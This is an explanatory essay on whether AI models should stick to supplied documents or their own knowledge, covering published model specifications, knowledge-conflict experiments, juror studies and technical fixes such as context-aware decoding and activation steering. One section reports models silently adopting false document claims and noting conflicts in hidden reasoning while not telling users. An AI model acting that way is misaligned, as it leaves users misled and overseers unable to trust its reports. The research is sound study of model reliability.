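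A closed task can still leave room for a comment. OpenAI gives the example of a short program meant to find the smallest number in a list. The program starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it meets a smaller number, so for the list 3, 5, 8 it returns 0 instead of 3. The model is asked only to label the types of data the program uses. If a user asks in a chat, the model should leave the mistake in the code and mention it underneath. If a developer has asked for only the modified code, the model should leave the mistake in without comment, because the output will probably go straight into a file, which a remark could break.

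The second answer follows the instruction but leaves the bug unreported. This seems acceptable for a single function that a programmer will test anyway. A firm that runs thousands of contracts through a model overnight would do better to provide a separate comments field, so that the model can translate or summarise each contract faithfully and still report a date that looks wrong.

In an extraction task, a model may be allowed to copy something that it should not supply on its own. OpenAI tells its models to refuse requests for private individuals' phone numbers. But when a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the model should make the spreadsheet, since the user already has the information. So if one graduate's number is missing, the model should leave the cell blank, even if it could produce a number for someone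 of that name from its training.

When a model grades work, the evidence it should use can be narrower than the prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user submits the same proof of Pythagoras' theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under the name Maria, and the two should get the same score. A rule that only confined the model to its sources would not exclude the names, because they are in the supplied text. The grader also needs to know which part of the text counts as evidence, much as jurors have to be told that the lawyers' speeches they hear in court are not evidence.

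A counterfactual question confines the model on only some points. Someone who asks how high an athlete could jump if gravity were half as strong wants the model to drop the true figure for gravity but keep the rest of physics. OpenAI exempts counterfactual reasoning, fiction and role-play from its rule on factual accuracy because a reasonable user would not expect the statements to be true, for example when a user asks for invented government statistics for a satirical article. Under Anthropic's constitution, similarly, Claude is not lying when it answers within a framework that is clear from context. Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to its followers without implying that it endorses the teaching. Both exemptions depend on the reader recognising the framework. The invented statistics would mislead people if they turned up in a business report.

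When a user wants advice, fact-checking or research, the answer needs to be right about the world. The model may go beyond the given sources for these tasks, but that does not mean it should rely on memory. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, OpenAI wants the model to search the web, and counts it as a violation to give the 2022 census figure as the current population. An adviser with a search tool can often use it to check a doubtful statement in the user's document instead of weighing its memory against the document.

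A model should treat a user's own false premises differently from false statements in a document it is summarising. Under the 2025 Spec, if a user begins "So you know how the Earth is flat?", the model briefly mentions the scientific consensus and asks why they are asking. If the user insists, the model keeps to its position without arguing further. OpenAI revised the Spec on 18 August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. But a user who pastes in a flat-Earth pamphlet and asks for its three main arguments has not claimed that the Earth is flat, and may be preparing to debate someone who does. The model should present the three arguments as the pamphlet's own.

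### Questions about an uploaded file

The customer who asks whether they are covered for a burst pipe could want either a reading of the booklet or advice. Their wording may show which, since "What does it say about pipes?" is about the booklet and "Should I claim?" is about what to do. The subject can also help. A question about how long claims usually take in practice probably goes beyond the booklet, since an insurer is unlikely to have printed the answer there. The rest of the conversation can help too. If the customer has already said that water is coming through the ceiling, they want more than a reading of the booklet.

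If the model still cannot tell whether the task is confined to its sources, it should consider the harm each mistake could do. Suppose the booklet covers burst pipes but does not mention that the customer can take a rejected claim to an independent complaints body. If the model answers only from the booklet, the customer may give up after a rejection. But if it mixes in what other insurers usually offer, the customer may rely on cover that this policy doesn't include.

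The model can avoid most of the damage from both mistakes by answering in two parts. It first reports what the booklet provides, citing the relevant clause, and then adds anything else the customer needs, making clear that the addition comes from general knowledge. For example, it could say, "Clause 4 covers burst pipes unless the house has been empty for 30 days. The booklet doesn't mention it, but you may be able to complain to an independent body if the insurer refuses." This takes only a few seconds to read, and a customer who wanted only the booklet can ignore the second sentence. The model should add only what is important to the customer, and if nothing is, the first part is enough.

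The model could instead ask the customer what they meant. OpenAI wants its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. A model asked about popular colleges in Rochester should list those in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant another Rochester. By the same reasoning, a model can answer from the booklet and say so. It should ask before doing something the customer can't easily undo, such as submitting a claim.

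Published examples are of limited help in cases like this. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples in the October 2026 Spec, several considerations all favor the same answer, so neither the model nor the reader learns what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A business that builds an assistant around a set of documents knows more than the model about who will use it and why, so the business should specify whether the model may add general knowledge and what to do when the documents contain no answer, rather than leave the model to infer this from each question.

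### Limits on confinement

The insurer's instruction to keep to the booklet should not prevent its assistant from warning a customer about a danger. Suppose the booklet tells customers to phone the claims line before doing anything else, and a customer reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen and asks what the booklet says to do first. OpenAI has a root-level rule that a model should try to prevent imminent real-world harm. In its example of a gas leak, the model suggests leaving the area and calling the emergency services or the gas supplier. Neither the insurer nor the customer can switch off a root-level rule.

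The danger has to be fairly clear before a model speaks up. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model is watching a live video of someone cooking. It should say nothing when the person steps away from a lit stove, but should speak up once black smoke is coming from the pan. Likewise, a model with a closed record should not interrupt a summary of the booklet just because it disagrees with the advice on preventing damp.

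An out-of-date medicine leaflet is a harder case. If a historian asks for a summary, the old dose is part of what they want to know. But if the user has mentioned that they are about to take the medicine, and the model remembers that doctors now consider the dose dangerous, it should say so. It should not quietly change the dose in the summary, because its memory may also be wrong. It is safer to report the leaflet's dose and tell the user to check with a pharmacist before taking any. If the model is mistaken, the user makes an unnecessary phone call, whereas a wrong dose in the summary could hurt them.

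Deception is the other main limit, and it depends heavily on wording. Suppose the booklet rules out cancelling the policy, but the law gives customers two weeks to change their minds. The model could truthfully say "The booklet does not allow cancellation", but "You cannot cancel" would be false, and a customer who believed it might lose money. OpenAI's rule against lying also covers deliberately leaving out information that would materially change what the user believes. A developer can override this rule, but only explicitly. An instruction to answer only from the booklet limits what the model may draw on, but does not explicitly permit it to present the booklet as the final authority on the customer's rights.

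At the least, the model should tell the customer that its answer covers only the booklet. In a comparable example, a developer tells a model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the Sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. OpenAI considers it misleading to give the kilometres without explanation. The exception is when the developer has explicitly marked the instruction as confidential.

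The limit on deception is weaker than the limit on danger, since a developer can get a model to deceive users to a considerable extent by explicitly telling it to. In one example in OpenAI's Spec, a company has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and tells it to say that it doesn't know whether it is based on GPT-4, or to deflect the question. The approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI adds that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies, which leaves OpenAI to deal with the developer afterwards. In a March 2026 account of its approach, OpenAI explained that it keeps the set of rules nobody can override relatively small to give users and developers as much freedom as possible.

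Anthropic's constitution protects users more firmly here. Whatever the business deploying Claude instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. It should also point them to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk. Under these rules, an insurer could still confine Claude to the booklet. But if a customer asked about their legal right to cancel, Claude would have to say it couldn't help with that question.

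Sometimes a model must stay within its sources even when the user wants it to add more. OpenAI lets its models translate, summarise or reformat some dangerous or private material that a user has pasted in, because the user already has it. But the model may not fill in missing parts or correct instructions meant for causing harm. If someone asks for a translation of a partly illegible recipe for an illegal drug, the model must leave the gaps in the translation, and the user cannot lift that restriction.

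## What models do when a source contradicts their knowledge

An insurer's assistant may describe terms that other insurers usually offer, even when told to answer only from the policy booklet. It can also make the opposite mistake and repeat an error from the booklet to a customer who wanted the truth. Researchers usually test for both mistakes by altering a document and asking a model about it. Their early results seemed contradictory, because models often ignored the document in one well-known experiment and nearly always followed it in another.

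### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that came with a passage containing the answer. They used software to replace that answer throughout the passage with another name of the same kind. One altered passage said that the United States declared war on Taiwan instead of Germany in 1917. When the researchers asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany.

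The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. The memorization ratio is *o* / (*o* + *s*), where *o* is the share of altered passages on which the model repeats the original answer and *s* is the share on which it gives the substitute. The ratio excludes the many replies that matched neither answer.

Most of the tests used T5, a Google model that the researchers trained further on sets of questions and answers. On questions from that training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest version of T5 to at least 50% for the largest. Models gave the original answer in up to 20% of all replies when trained on one question set and up to 75% when trained on another. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) summarizes these results as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time, but that is an average of widely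 varying rates.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, created contradictions differently. They asked eight models questions without a document and had each model explain its answers. For each question, they then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. One passage gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, cites a government website and mentions the royal palace there. The researchers threw out passages that did not clearly support the new answer. They also dropped any question on which a model changed its answer after reading its own explanation, because the model had no firm answer to contradict.

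When a model was given two of these passages and none supporting its own answer, it rarely kept that answer. The memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. The ChatGPT result is presumably the source of the 96% deference rate that Jeripity Venkata contrasts with Longpre and colleagues' 47%.

Xie and colleagues also tested the same models on passages with swapped names, and the models mostly kept their original answers. One altered passage said that London, the capital of the USA, has the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT still gave the capital as Washington. The rest of that sentence points to Washington, which gives a capable model good reason to doubt London. Both tests used the same models, so much of the difference in results must come from how the passages were written. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) goes further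 and calls the earlier resistance "an artifact of crude substitutions".

That is probably too strong, because Longpre and colleagues also trained their models on many of the answers. In one comparison, the memorization ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared there. Xie and colleagues tested general-purpose models without this extra training.

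The difference between the two kinds of passage is smaller in at least one newer model. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the passage's answer than to the competing answer in 88% of 400 name-swapped examples and 98% of 400 examples with fluent passages. These figures don't measure how often the model gave the passage's answer in its written replies.

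### Five models and one false sentence

Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, argues that such studies appear to disagree only because they put models in different situations. A model may see a single document, may have already given its own answer, or may have been told which source to use. To compare these situations, Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions from PopQA, a public set of questions about people, places and creative works. The questions fell into three equal groups, from obscure to famous, based on how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page each month.

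For each question, Jeripity Venkata randomly picked a wrong answer of the right type and stated it as fact in a single sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed that film.) Five models then answered under several conditions. The main experiment took 8,970 calls to the models, including the plain questions that established what each model would say unaided. Another 1,000 calls tested the effect of instructions, using 100 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of replies that adopted the false answer.

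| What the model received | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The false sentence, then the question | 99.1 | 98.4 | 97.6 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
| "You said", the model's unaided answer, "Now", the false sentence and the question, all in one message | 94.2 | 98.2 | 97.1 | 70.0 | 80.2 |
| The question and the model's unaided answer as earlier messages, then "New source disagrees", the false sentence and the question again | 85.1 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
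| An instruction to answer "Based ONLY on the following document", then the false sentence and the question | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| An instruction to "Use your own knowledge, not the document", then the false sentence and the question | 7.6 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 70.8 |

When they saw only the false answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted it almost every time. They did so noticeably less often when their own answer appeared earlier in the conversation. Reminding them of that answer within a single message had much less effect. Jeripity Venkata suggests that these models may treat "You said" as the user's claim rather than their own commitment. But only the version with earlier messages included the words "New source disagrees", so some of the extra resistance may come from announcing the conflict rather than from the model's commitment to its answer.

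In that version, most models also adopted the false answer less often on famous subjects. Claude adopted it for 95.3% of the obscure questions and 71.7% of the famous ones. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 94.6% to 71.0% and Llama's from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's barely changed. (The paper later gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate on famous facts, which looks like a mistake.)

Jeripity Venkata fitted a logistic regression to these replies, with the natural logarithm of page views as the predictor. The odds of adopting the false answer fell by 31% to 40%, depending on the model, each time page views increased by a factor of about 2.7. Claude's coefficient was −0.391, so its odds are about 59% lower for a subject with ten times the page views.

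Instructions made the biggest difference. Every model used the false sentence when the prompt told it to use only the document, no matter how famous the subject was. When the prompt asked for the model's own knowledge, the three commercial models mostly stopped using the sentence, but Llama still used it about half the time and DeepSeek about 70% of the time. That prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, which may have helped the models reject the sentence.

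The percentages for these two instructions leave out replies that gave neither the false answer nor the model's original one. When Gemini was meant to use its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer on about 6 of the 100 questions, so a rate of 11.8% implies that only about half of its replies were counted. The excluded replies show that a model can stop following a document without returning to its original answer.

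The experiment has other limits. It is the work of one author, its documents are one sentence long, and most of its questions are about creative works. Some of the random answers were absurd, such as one that made an ancient Assyrian king the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The models had also answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases the document did not contradict a correct answer. Because Jeripity Venkata did not compare fluent passages with clumsy ones, the evidence for the explanation of the older disagreement still comes mainly from Xie and colleagues' experiment.

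### When the contradiction is plausible

Sun and colleagues got much worse results when they told models to ignore the document. Their test used real contradictions between Wikipedia passages, along with other verified material. In one example, the model's own answer is that people in the village of Kodimunai mostly work in fishing, but according to the passage, many work in fields such as IT, medicine and education.

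The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and choose from four options based on its own belief. It picked its usual answer 89.2% of the time when the passage supported that answer, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was far-fetched.

They also ran the reverse test, in which the model had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage made a far-fetched claim than when it matched the model's knowledge. So telling the model to "only use the document" worked much less well here than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment. Conflict made little difference when models only had to copy the relevant sentence.

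The two studies differ in too many ways to say exactly why GPT-5.5 was so much better than GPT-5.2 at setting a document aside. GPT-5.5 is newer and was given the warning about errors. The random one-line claims may also have been easier to reject, which would fit the difference Sun and colleagues found between plausible and far-fetched passages.

Their results suggest that the risk depends on the task. A model summarising a strange document may revert to its prior knowledge, and Sun and colleagues saw something similar in a model grading answers against a key. A model checking a document for errors is more likely to make mistakes when the errors are plausible, and human readers would also be most likely to miss those errors.

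### Passages on both sides, and passages on neither

A search usually returns several passages, and some may agree with the model. Xie and colleagues tested how such mixed evidence affects the memorization ratio, a measure of how often a model keeps its original answer. When GPT-4 was given one passage supporting its answer and one against it, the ratio was 65%, compared with 9% when both passages were against it. With one passage in favour and two against, the ratio was 50%. The researchers call this confirmation bias. ChatGPT kept its answer less often, with ratios of 43% when the passages were evenly split and 30% when they were two to one against it.

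The order of the passages strongly affected some models. Llama 2 7B had a ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 83% when the contradicting passage came first. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed. A developer could therefore change some models' answers just by reordering search results.

Irrelevant passages can also keep a model from using what it knows. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2024) first tested which facts each of six models could state without help. It then tested the same facts with up to four irrelevant passages in the prompt. The instructions told the models to combine the passages with their own knowledge, and "unknown" was one of the options.

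On one set of factual questions, five of the six models chose "unknown" between 48% and 81% of the time, even though they had just shown that they could answer. OpenAI's o1 did so only 6% of the time. When the researchers instructed the models to write out what they knew before answering, the rate fell below 5% for all six. The knowledge was still available, but most of the models weren't using it. (Jeripity Venkata cites this paper for irrelevant passages suppressing the trained answer in over 60% of cases, but Cheng and colleagues give that figure for scientific knowledge.)

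A passage that supplies only part of what the model needs can cause the same problem. For example, a passage might say that a fictional character was born on Earth when the question asks for the shape of the character's home planet, so the model has to supply the shape of Earth itself. In a set of questions about invented organisms, Llama 3.1 70B answered "unknown" 24% of the time with no passage and 63% of the time with a passage that gave it part of the answer. Cheng and colleagues read 200 of its failures and found that in 93.5% of them it had relied on the passage and the answer options, and its responses even cited a lack of information.

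So an assistant may fail to tell the insurance customer about the independent complaints body because the booklet doesn't mention it, even if the developer has allowed the assistant to use general knowledge.

### Fame or changeability

Xie and colleagues, and later Jeripity Venkata, found that models are more likely to keep their answers when a source contradicts them if the subject is famous, probably because they saw those facts more often in training. When GPT-4 was given passages supporting both its own answer and a conflicting one, its memorization ratio, which measures how often it kept its answer rather than switching, reached 80% for the most famous subjects.

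*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that a fact's changeability was a better predictor than fame of how far a passage shifted a model's answers. The paper estimated changeability by counting how often people had edited the fact in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Llama 2 adopted the passage's answer in 78% of cases where the fact had never changed, but in only 61% where it had. The number of edits had a correlation of −0.27 with how far a passage shifted the model's answers, compared with 0.10 for fame.

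Models' difficulty in accepting new information about facts that change is a problem for anyone who relies on retrieval, because those are the facts for which people most need a fresh document. The researchers think a model has seen several competing answers to such questions in training, and a single passage cannot easily displace them all. But they tested only three small models, and all their predictors together explained about 14% of the variation.

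Jeripity Venkata also counted Wikidata edits but got the opposite result. Across the 450 questions, fame predicted resistance and edits did not. This was a weak test of changeability, though, because the count covered every edit to a subject's entry. A correction to Rand Paul's committee work would have made his father's identity look changeable. Some questions also asked about facts that don't change, such as who directed a finished film. Jeripity Venkata accepts that changeability may matter more for facts that do change, and this seems the most reasonable reading of the two studies.

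Neither measure shows whether the model's answer is correct. A model that keeps its own answer when a source contradicts it will usually be right about famous and stable facts. But if the question is who currently holds an office, it may name someone who has since left.

### Longer documents and newer models

As Augenstein warned, artificial tests exaggerate how often models reject a document. With real search results, models made more use of documents from fact-checking sites, probably because these are direct and assertive, and were less faithful to long documents. Sun and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Kortukov and others that also found models updated their answers fairly readily from real documents. But a model was more likely to keep its original wrong answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing.

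*MemoReason* (2026) tested models on partly unfamiliar documents by replacing a varying share of the names in each with fictitious ones, then asking reasoning questions about the text. Accuracy fell for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models as the share rose towards half, and partly recovered as it approached 100%. A half-altered document still contains familiar names, but its claims about them conflict with what the model learned. Most real documents with mistakes are like this, since nearly everything in them is correct. Testing a model on wholly invented material could therefore make it look more reliable than it will be in use.

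*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compares recent GPT, Claude, Gemini and open models. When a document contradicted what the models knew, they gave the document's answer most of the time on all but one set of questions. GPT and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the open models. Models were more likely to accept contradictions based on exam questions in professional and academic subjects, especially psychology, than those in established tests.

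The same experiments recorded whether each model mentioned the conflict. Gemini and two open models noted it much more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering, which users may never see, than in the explanation they gave the user. The most common outcome, though, was that a model followed the document without mentioning a conflict anywhere, which the paper calls "silent adoption". Models that flagged a conflict tended to keep their own answer, so users were least likely to get a warning when the document had changed the answer. Psychology, where the documents misled models most, also had the fewest warnings.

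Silently adopting a source's claim is a serious fault in an adviser, but it may be what someone wants from a tool that copies figures out of invoices. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues against any fixed rule for resolving these conflicts. It gives the example of two answers that were faithful to search results, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article. Always trusting the model's memory would be no better, because memory is unreliable on obscure subjects.

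How often a model follows its sources therefore doesn't measure how well it behaves. Claude deferred to false sentences 99% of the time, which would mislead someone who wanted the truth, but giving the same false names was correct under the instruction to use only the document. Researchers have also scored the same reply in opposite ways. ChatGPT answered "uncertain" 72% of the time when it saw a single irrelevant passage, which was what Xie and colleagues wanted from a model without evidence. Cheng and colleagues had told their models to use their own knowledge as well, and counted "unknown" as a failure.

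## Making a model keep to its sources

A developer who has restricted a task to its sources still has to get the model to comply. Judges face a similar problem when jurors hear something they shouldn't have, and they usually tell the jurors to disregard it. Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested how well this works, and their results give a rough benchmark for what an instruction can achieve with people.

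### Jurors and judges told to disregard evidence

Most of these experiments give several groups of people the same fictional trial. One group never hears a particular piece of evidence, another hears it and may use it, and a third hears it but is told to ignore it. If the instruction works, the third group should decide the case the same way as the first.

*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers gave college students a weak murder case. Without a recording of the defendant's phone call, 24% voted to convict. When the judge admitted a recording of the call, in which the defendant made incriminating statements, 79% did. Two more groups heard the recording but were told to ignore it. Of those told that the police had made it illegally, 55% voted to convict, compared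 with 24% of those told that it was too unclear to make out.

People seem to find it easier to set aside information they distrust than information that is reliable but off limits. In another experiment, students rated how nice a teaching assistant was, some of them after hearing an unpleasant story about her. The average rating was 9.3 out of 10 among students who hadn't heard the story and 6.6 among those who had. It was 6.7 when the speaker asked students to disregard the story because it had been wrong to repeat it, but 8.1 when the speaker explained that the story was about someone else. A model that must leave out the correct date of the UK's withdrawal from the EU is in the harder position, because it has no reason to doubt the date.

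*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructions to disregard it did not fully remove the effect. The researchers suggest that jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling.

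The kind of explanation probably matters. In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024), about 56% of participants found a defendant guilty of stealing from an employer's safe when the evidence was ambiguous. The figure was 94% when the evidence included an illegal recording of the defendant admitting the theft. A plain instruction to ignore the recording lowered it to about 82%. An explanation of the defendant's constitutional rights, which gave participants no reason to doubt the confession, did no better.

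Two other instructions brought the figure to about 75%. In one, participants were warned that ignoring the recording would be difficult and were asked to make an effort. In the other, they were offered 50 cents for matching the majority verdict of people who had never heard it. But in another part of the experiment, evidence of an earlier crime did not make a guilty verdict significantly more likely in any of five versions, so there was no bias to remove. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) likewise found that mock jurors could ignore neutral evidence but not unusual evidence.

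Sklansky (2013) argues that legal scholars have been too pessimistic about instructions to disregard evidence. In 33 published experiments on mock jurors, some instructions worked, some failed and some backfired, and researchers rarely replicated a specific result. In a 1950s study, mock juries awarded an average of $37,000 against a driver they knew was insured, but $46,000 after the judge told them to disregard the insurance. A London study found that an instruction completely removed the effect of a previous conviction, though later authors often misreported this finding. Sklansky also distinguishes forgetting evidence from giving it less weight. Giving it less weight may be enough, since trials are imperfect anyway. Engel and colleagues' results fit this view fairly well, since their instructions removed part of the bias.

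Judges have legal training and often have to exclude evidence, so they might do better than jurors. Wistrich and colleagues tested 265 judges at five conferences. The judges read short cases, some with information they were supposed to disregard and some without it. Where the judges themselves had to decide whether to admit the information, the last column covers only those who excluded it.

| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who had not seen it | Judges who had seen it |
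|---|---|---|---|
| The plaintiff's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The plaintiff's demand for $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| An alleged rape victim's sexual history | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
| A plaintiff's old convictions for fraud | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
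| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search had found | Found grounds for the search | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| A confession obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The last two differences could easily be due to chance, and the one for the fraud convictions was borderline. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have been more careful about the search and the confession because those rulings are more likely to face a serious appeal. The samples were also small, and in the search case the test had only a 20.5% chance of detecting a true difference of ten percentage points.

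They mainly recommend keeping the information away from the person who decides. One judge could run the settlement talks and rule on disputes over evidence, and another could decide the case.

### Whether a model can act as if it did not know

Most of this research is about something people heard shortly before they decided, so it is more like telling a model to ignore a document than telling it to ignore stored knowledge. The best parallel for stored knowledge is the police search, where judges who knew what the search had found had to decide whether the officer had good grounds beforehand. A similar test for a model is to ask it to forecast a past event as if the outcome were still unknown.

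Suppose someone asks a model to forecast, as of June 2019, whether the UK would leave the EU on 31 January 2020. The deadline at the time was 31 October 2019, so a forecaster without hindsight would have given the later date a low probability. If the model puts it at 80%, it is probably using its knowledge of the outcome, even if its explanation mentions only what people knew by June 2019. A single forecast could be right by luck, so a proper test needs many questions. Comparing the answers with those of an older model whose training ended before the events also helps.

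Qian and colleagues' test on economic data is discouraging, because telling GPT-5 to answer as of an earlier date changed how it labelled its answers but hardly changed their accuracy. Engel and colleagues gave people a similar task, offering them money for guessing the verdict of an uninformed majority, and they adjusted only partially.

A model can do many closed tasks without pretending not to know things. To extract the withdrawal date from the supply contract, it only has to copy 2021, and knowing that the real date was in 2020 does no harm. Setting aside outside knowledge matters more when the sources leave room for judgment. A model deciding on a refund for a phone may read an ambiguous repair report differently because it knows that the brand has bad batteries.

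### Instructions and required quotations

The easiest method is to tell the model to use only the sources and to reply "not stated" if they don't contain the answer. This worked every time on Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence documents, but less well on Sun and colleagues' far-fetched passages. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes such prompts as easy to implement but only an indirect form of control.

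A developer can make the instruction easier to enforce by requiring the model to quote the sentence that supports its answer before writing the answer. In the copying task, Sun and colleagues found that a conflict with stored knowledge made little difference. The copied sentence also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts its next words. Ordinary software can then check that the quotation appears word for word in the source and reject the answer if it does not.

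The extra text makes each answer slightly slower and more expensive. The check also misses some errors, because a genuine quotation may not support the answer. An insurer's assistant could quote the clause on burst pipes correctly and then say the policy also covers a damaged carpet, based on what other policies usually include. It could also leave out an exception elsewhere in the booklet.

### Separate calls and placeholders

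Two-stage extraction is a rough software equivalent of Wistrich and colleagues' proposal to divide a case between two judges. The model first receives the full document and copies out every passage relevant to the question. A second call, which starts from an empty context window, then receives only the question and those passages, so hints from the user, irrelevant search results and the model's earlier answers cannot influence it. Excluding earlier answers is useful because Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted false answers less often when their own earlier answer was in the conversation.

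But a second judge may not know what happened in the settlement talks, whereas the model has the same stored knowledge in both calls. Two-stage extraction therefore removes distracting text but not that knowledge. It also roughly doubles the number of calls, though the second is usually short. The main risk is that the first call misses something. If it copies the clause on burst pipes but not the one that excludes houses left empty for 30 days, the second call cannot recover the exception. For a short contract, it may be safer to supply the whole document.

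Placeholders deal with stored knowledge more directly, and are about as close as a developer can get to using a model that knows nothing about the subject. Software replaces names with neutral labels before the model reads the text, and restores them afterwards. If the repair report is about "Phone A", the model cannot connect it with the brand's reputation. A teacher could similarly remove students' names before a model grades their essays.

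If the model only has to report a date, a placeholder is even more reliable. If the contract reads "withdrawal on DATE 1", the model can write a summary containing "DATE 1", and the software then fills in 31 January 2021. The model never sees the actual date, so it cannot correct it. This doesn't work if the model has to use the date, for example to work out whether a delivery came before or after it.

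The software also has to find every name, nickname and product number, and the remaining details may still identify the subject. For example, a city that contains the Washington Monument is easy to recognise under any label. Partial replacement may be worse than none, since *MemoReason* found that models reasoned worst over documents in which about half the names were fictitious. Removing names can also keep the model from using knowledge that the task requires, such as which drugs are dangerous to combine when it checks a prescription.

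### Training on altered documents

Instead of changing the prompt, a developer can train the model to rely on what it reads over what it remembers. The developer replaces a fact in a passage, asks the model a question about it and rewards the altered answer. For the passage in which the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917, training rewards "Taiwan" and not "Germany", so the model's parameters gradually change to favor the passage. Longpre and colleagues used their altered passages for training as well as testing, and the training made their models rely less on memory.

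Training takes more work than writing a prompt. The developer has to prepare the examples, be able to change the model's parameters and repeat the work for each new model. The examples also have to be varied, because a model trained only on clumsy name swaps might learn to recognise those without becoming more faithful to ordinary documents.

A more serious problem is that the model may learn to follow any document in any task. The developer can reduce this risk by including some examples where the instruction confines the model to the passage and the correct answer is Taiwan, and others where the user wants the historical fact and the correct answer is Germany. The model would then learn to respond to the instruction and not just to the presence of a document. Examples in which the passage contains no answer could teach the model to say so.

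### Context-aware decoding

A developer can also leave the parameters alone and change how the model chooses each word, a step called decoding. Before each word, the model gives every candidate a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities. In context-aware decoding, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, the software obtains the scores twice, with and without the document in the prompt. It then calculates

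new score = (1 + *a*) × score with the document − *a* × score without it.

The number *a* sets how strong the adjustment is. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the model is about to write, in its summary of the contract, the year the UK withdrew.

| Candidate | Score with the document | Score without it | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, the document's answer | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × (−1.0) = 2.0 |
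| 2020, the remembered answer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.0 |

A candidate's probability is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each candidate's score. With only these two candidates, the probability of 2021 rises from 38% to 73%.

The formula exaggerates whatever difference the document made. Without the document, 2020 led by 3.5. The document cut that lead to 0.5, a change of 3. The formula increases that change by half, to 4.5, which puts 2021 ahead by 1. If an irrelevant document leaves all the scores unchanged, the two terms combine to give the original scores.

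The same exaggeration can create an error. Suppose instead that the contract correctly dates the withdrawal to 2020, but also says that deliveries begin in 2021. Reading it might raise the score for 2021 to 1.5, while 2020 scores 2.0. An ordinary model would then most likely give the right year. Without the document, the scores are still 2.5 for 2020 and −1.0 for 2021, so the adjusted scores are 1.5 × 2.0 − 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.75 for 2020 and 1.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × (−1.0) = 2.75 for 2021. The wrong year has a probability of 73%, although the document and the model's memory agree on 2020. A later method, AdaCAD, tries to reduce such errors by varying the adjustment with the amount of conflict between the two.

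Context-aware decoding needs no training, but the model has to process two versions of the prompt for every answer. The developer also needs access to the model's scores for candidate words, which many commercial services provide only in part or not at all.

### Steering the model's internal activity

The most direct method changes the calculations inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Lou and colleagues found that moving these numbers along a single direction could shift whether a model relied on a source or on its own memory.

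The researchers used pairs of prompts with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt might ask for the capital of France, and the other would put the sentence "The capital of France is Lyon" before the same question. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false passage, including in four rewordings, but answered wrongly with it.

For each layer, they averaged the activations at the end of the question, once for the prompts with a passage and once for those without. They chose a layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. Subtracting the average with a passage from the average without one gave them the steering direction, *v*. When the model later answers a question, software replaces the activations *h* at that layer with

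*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

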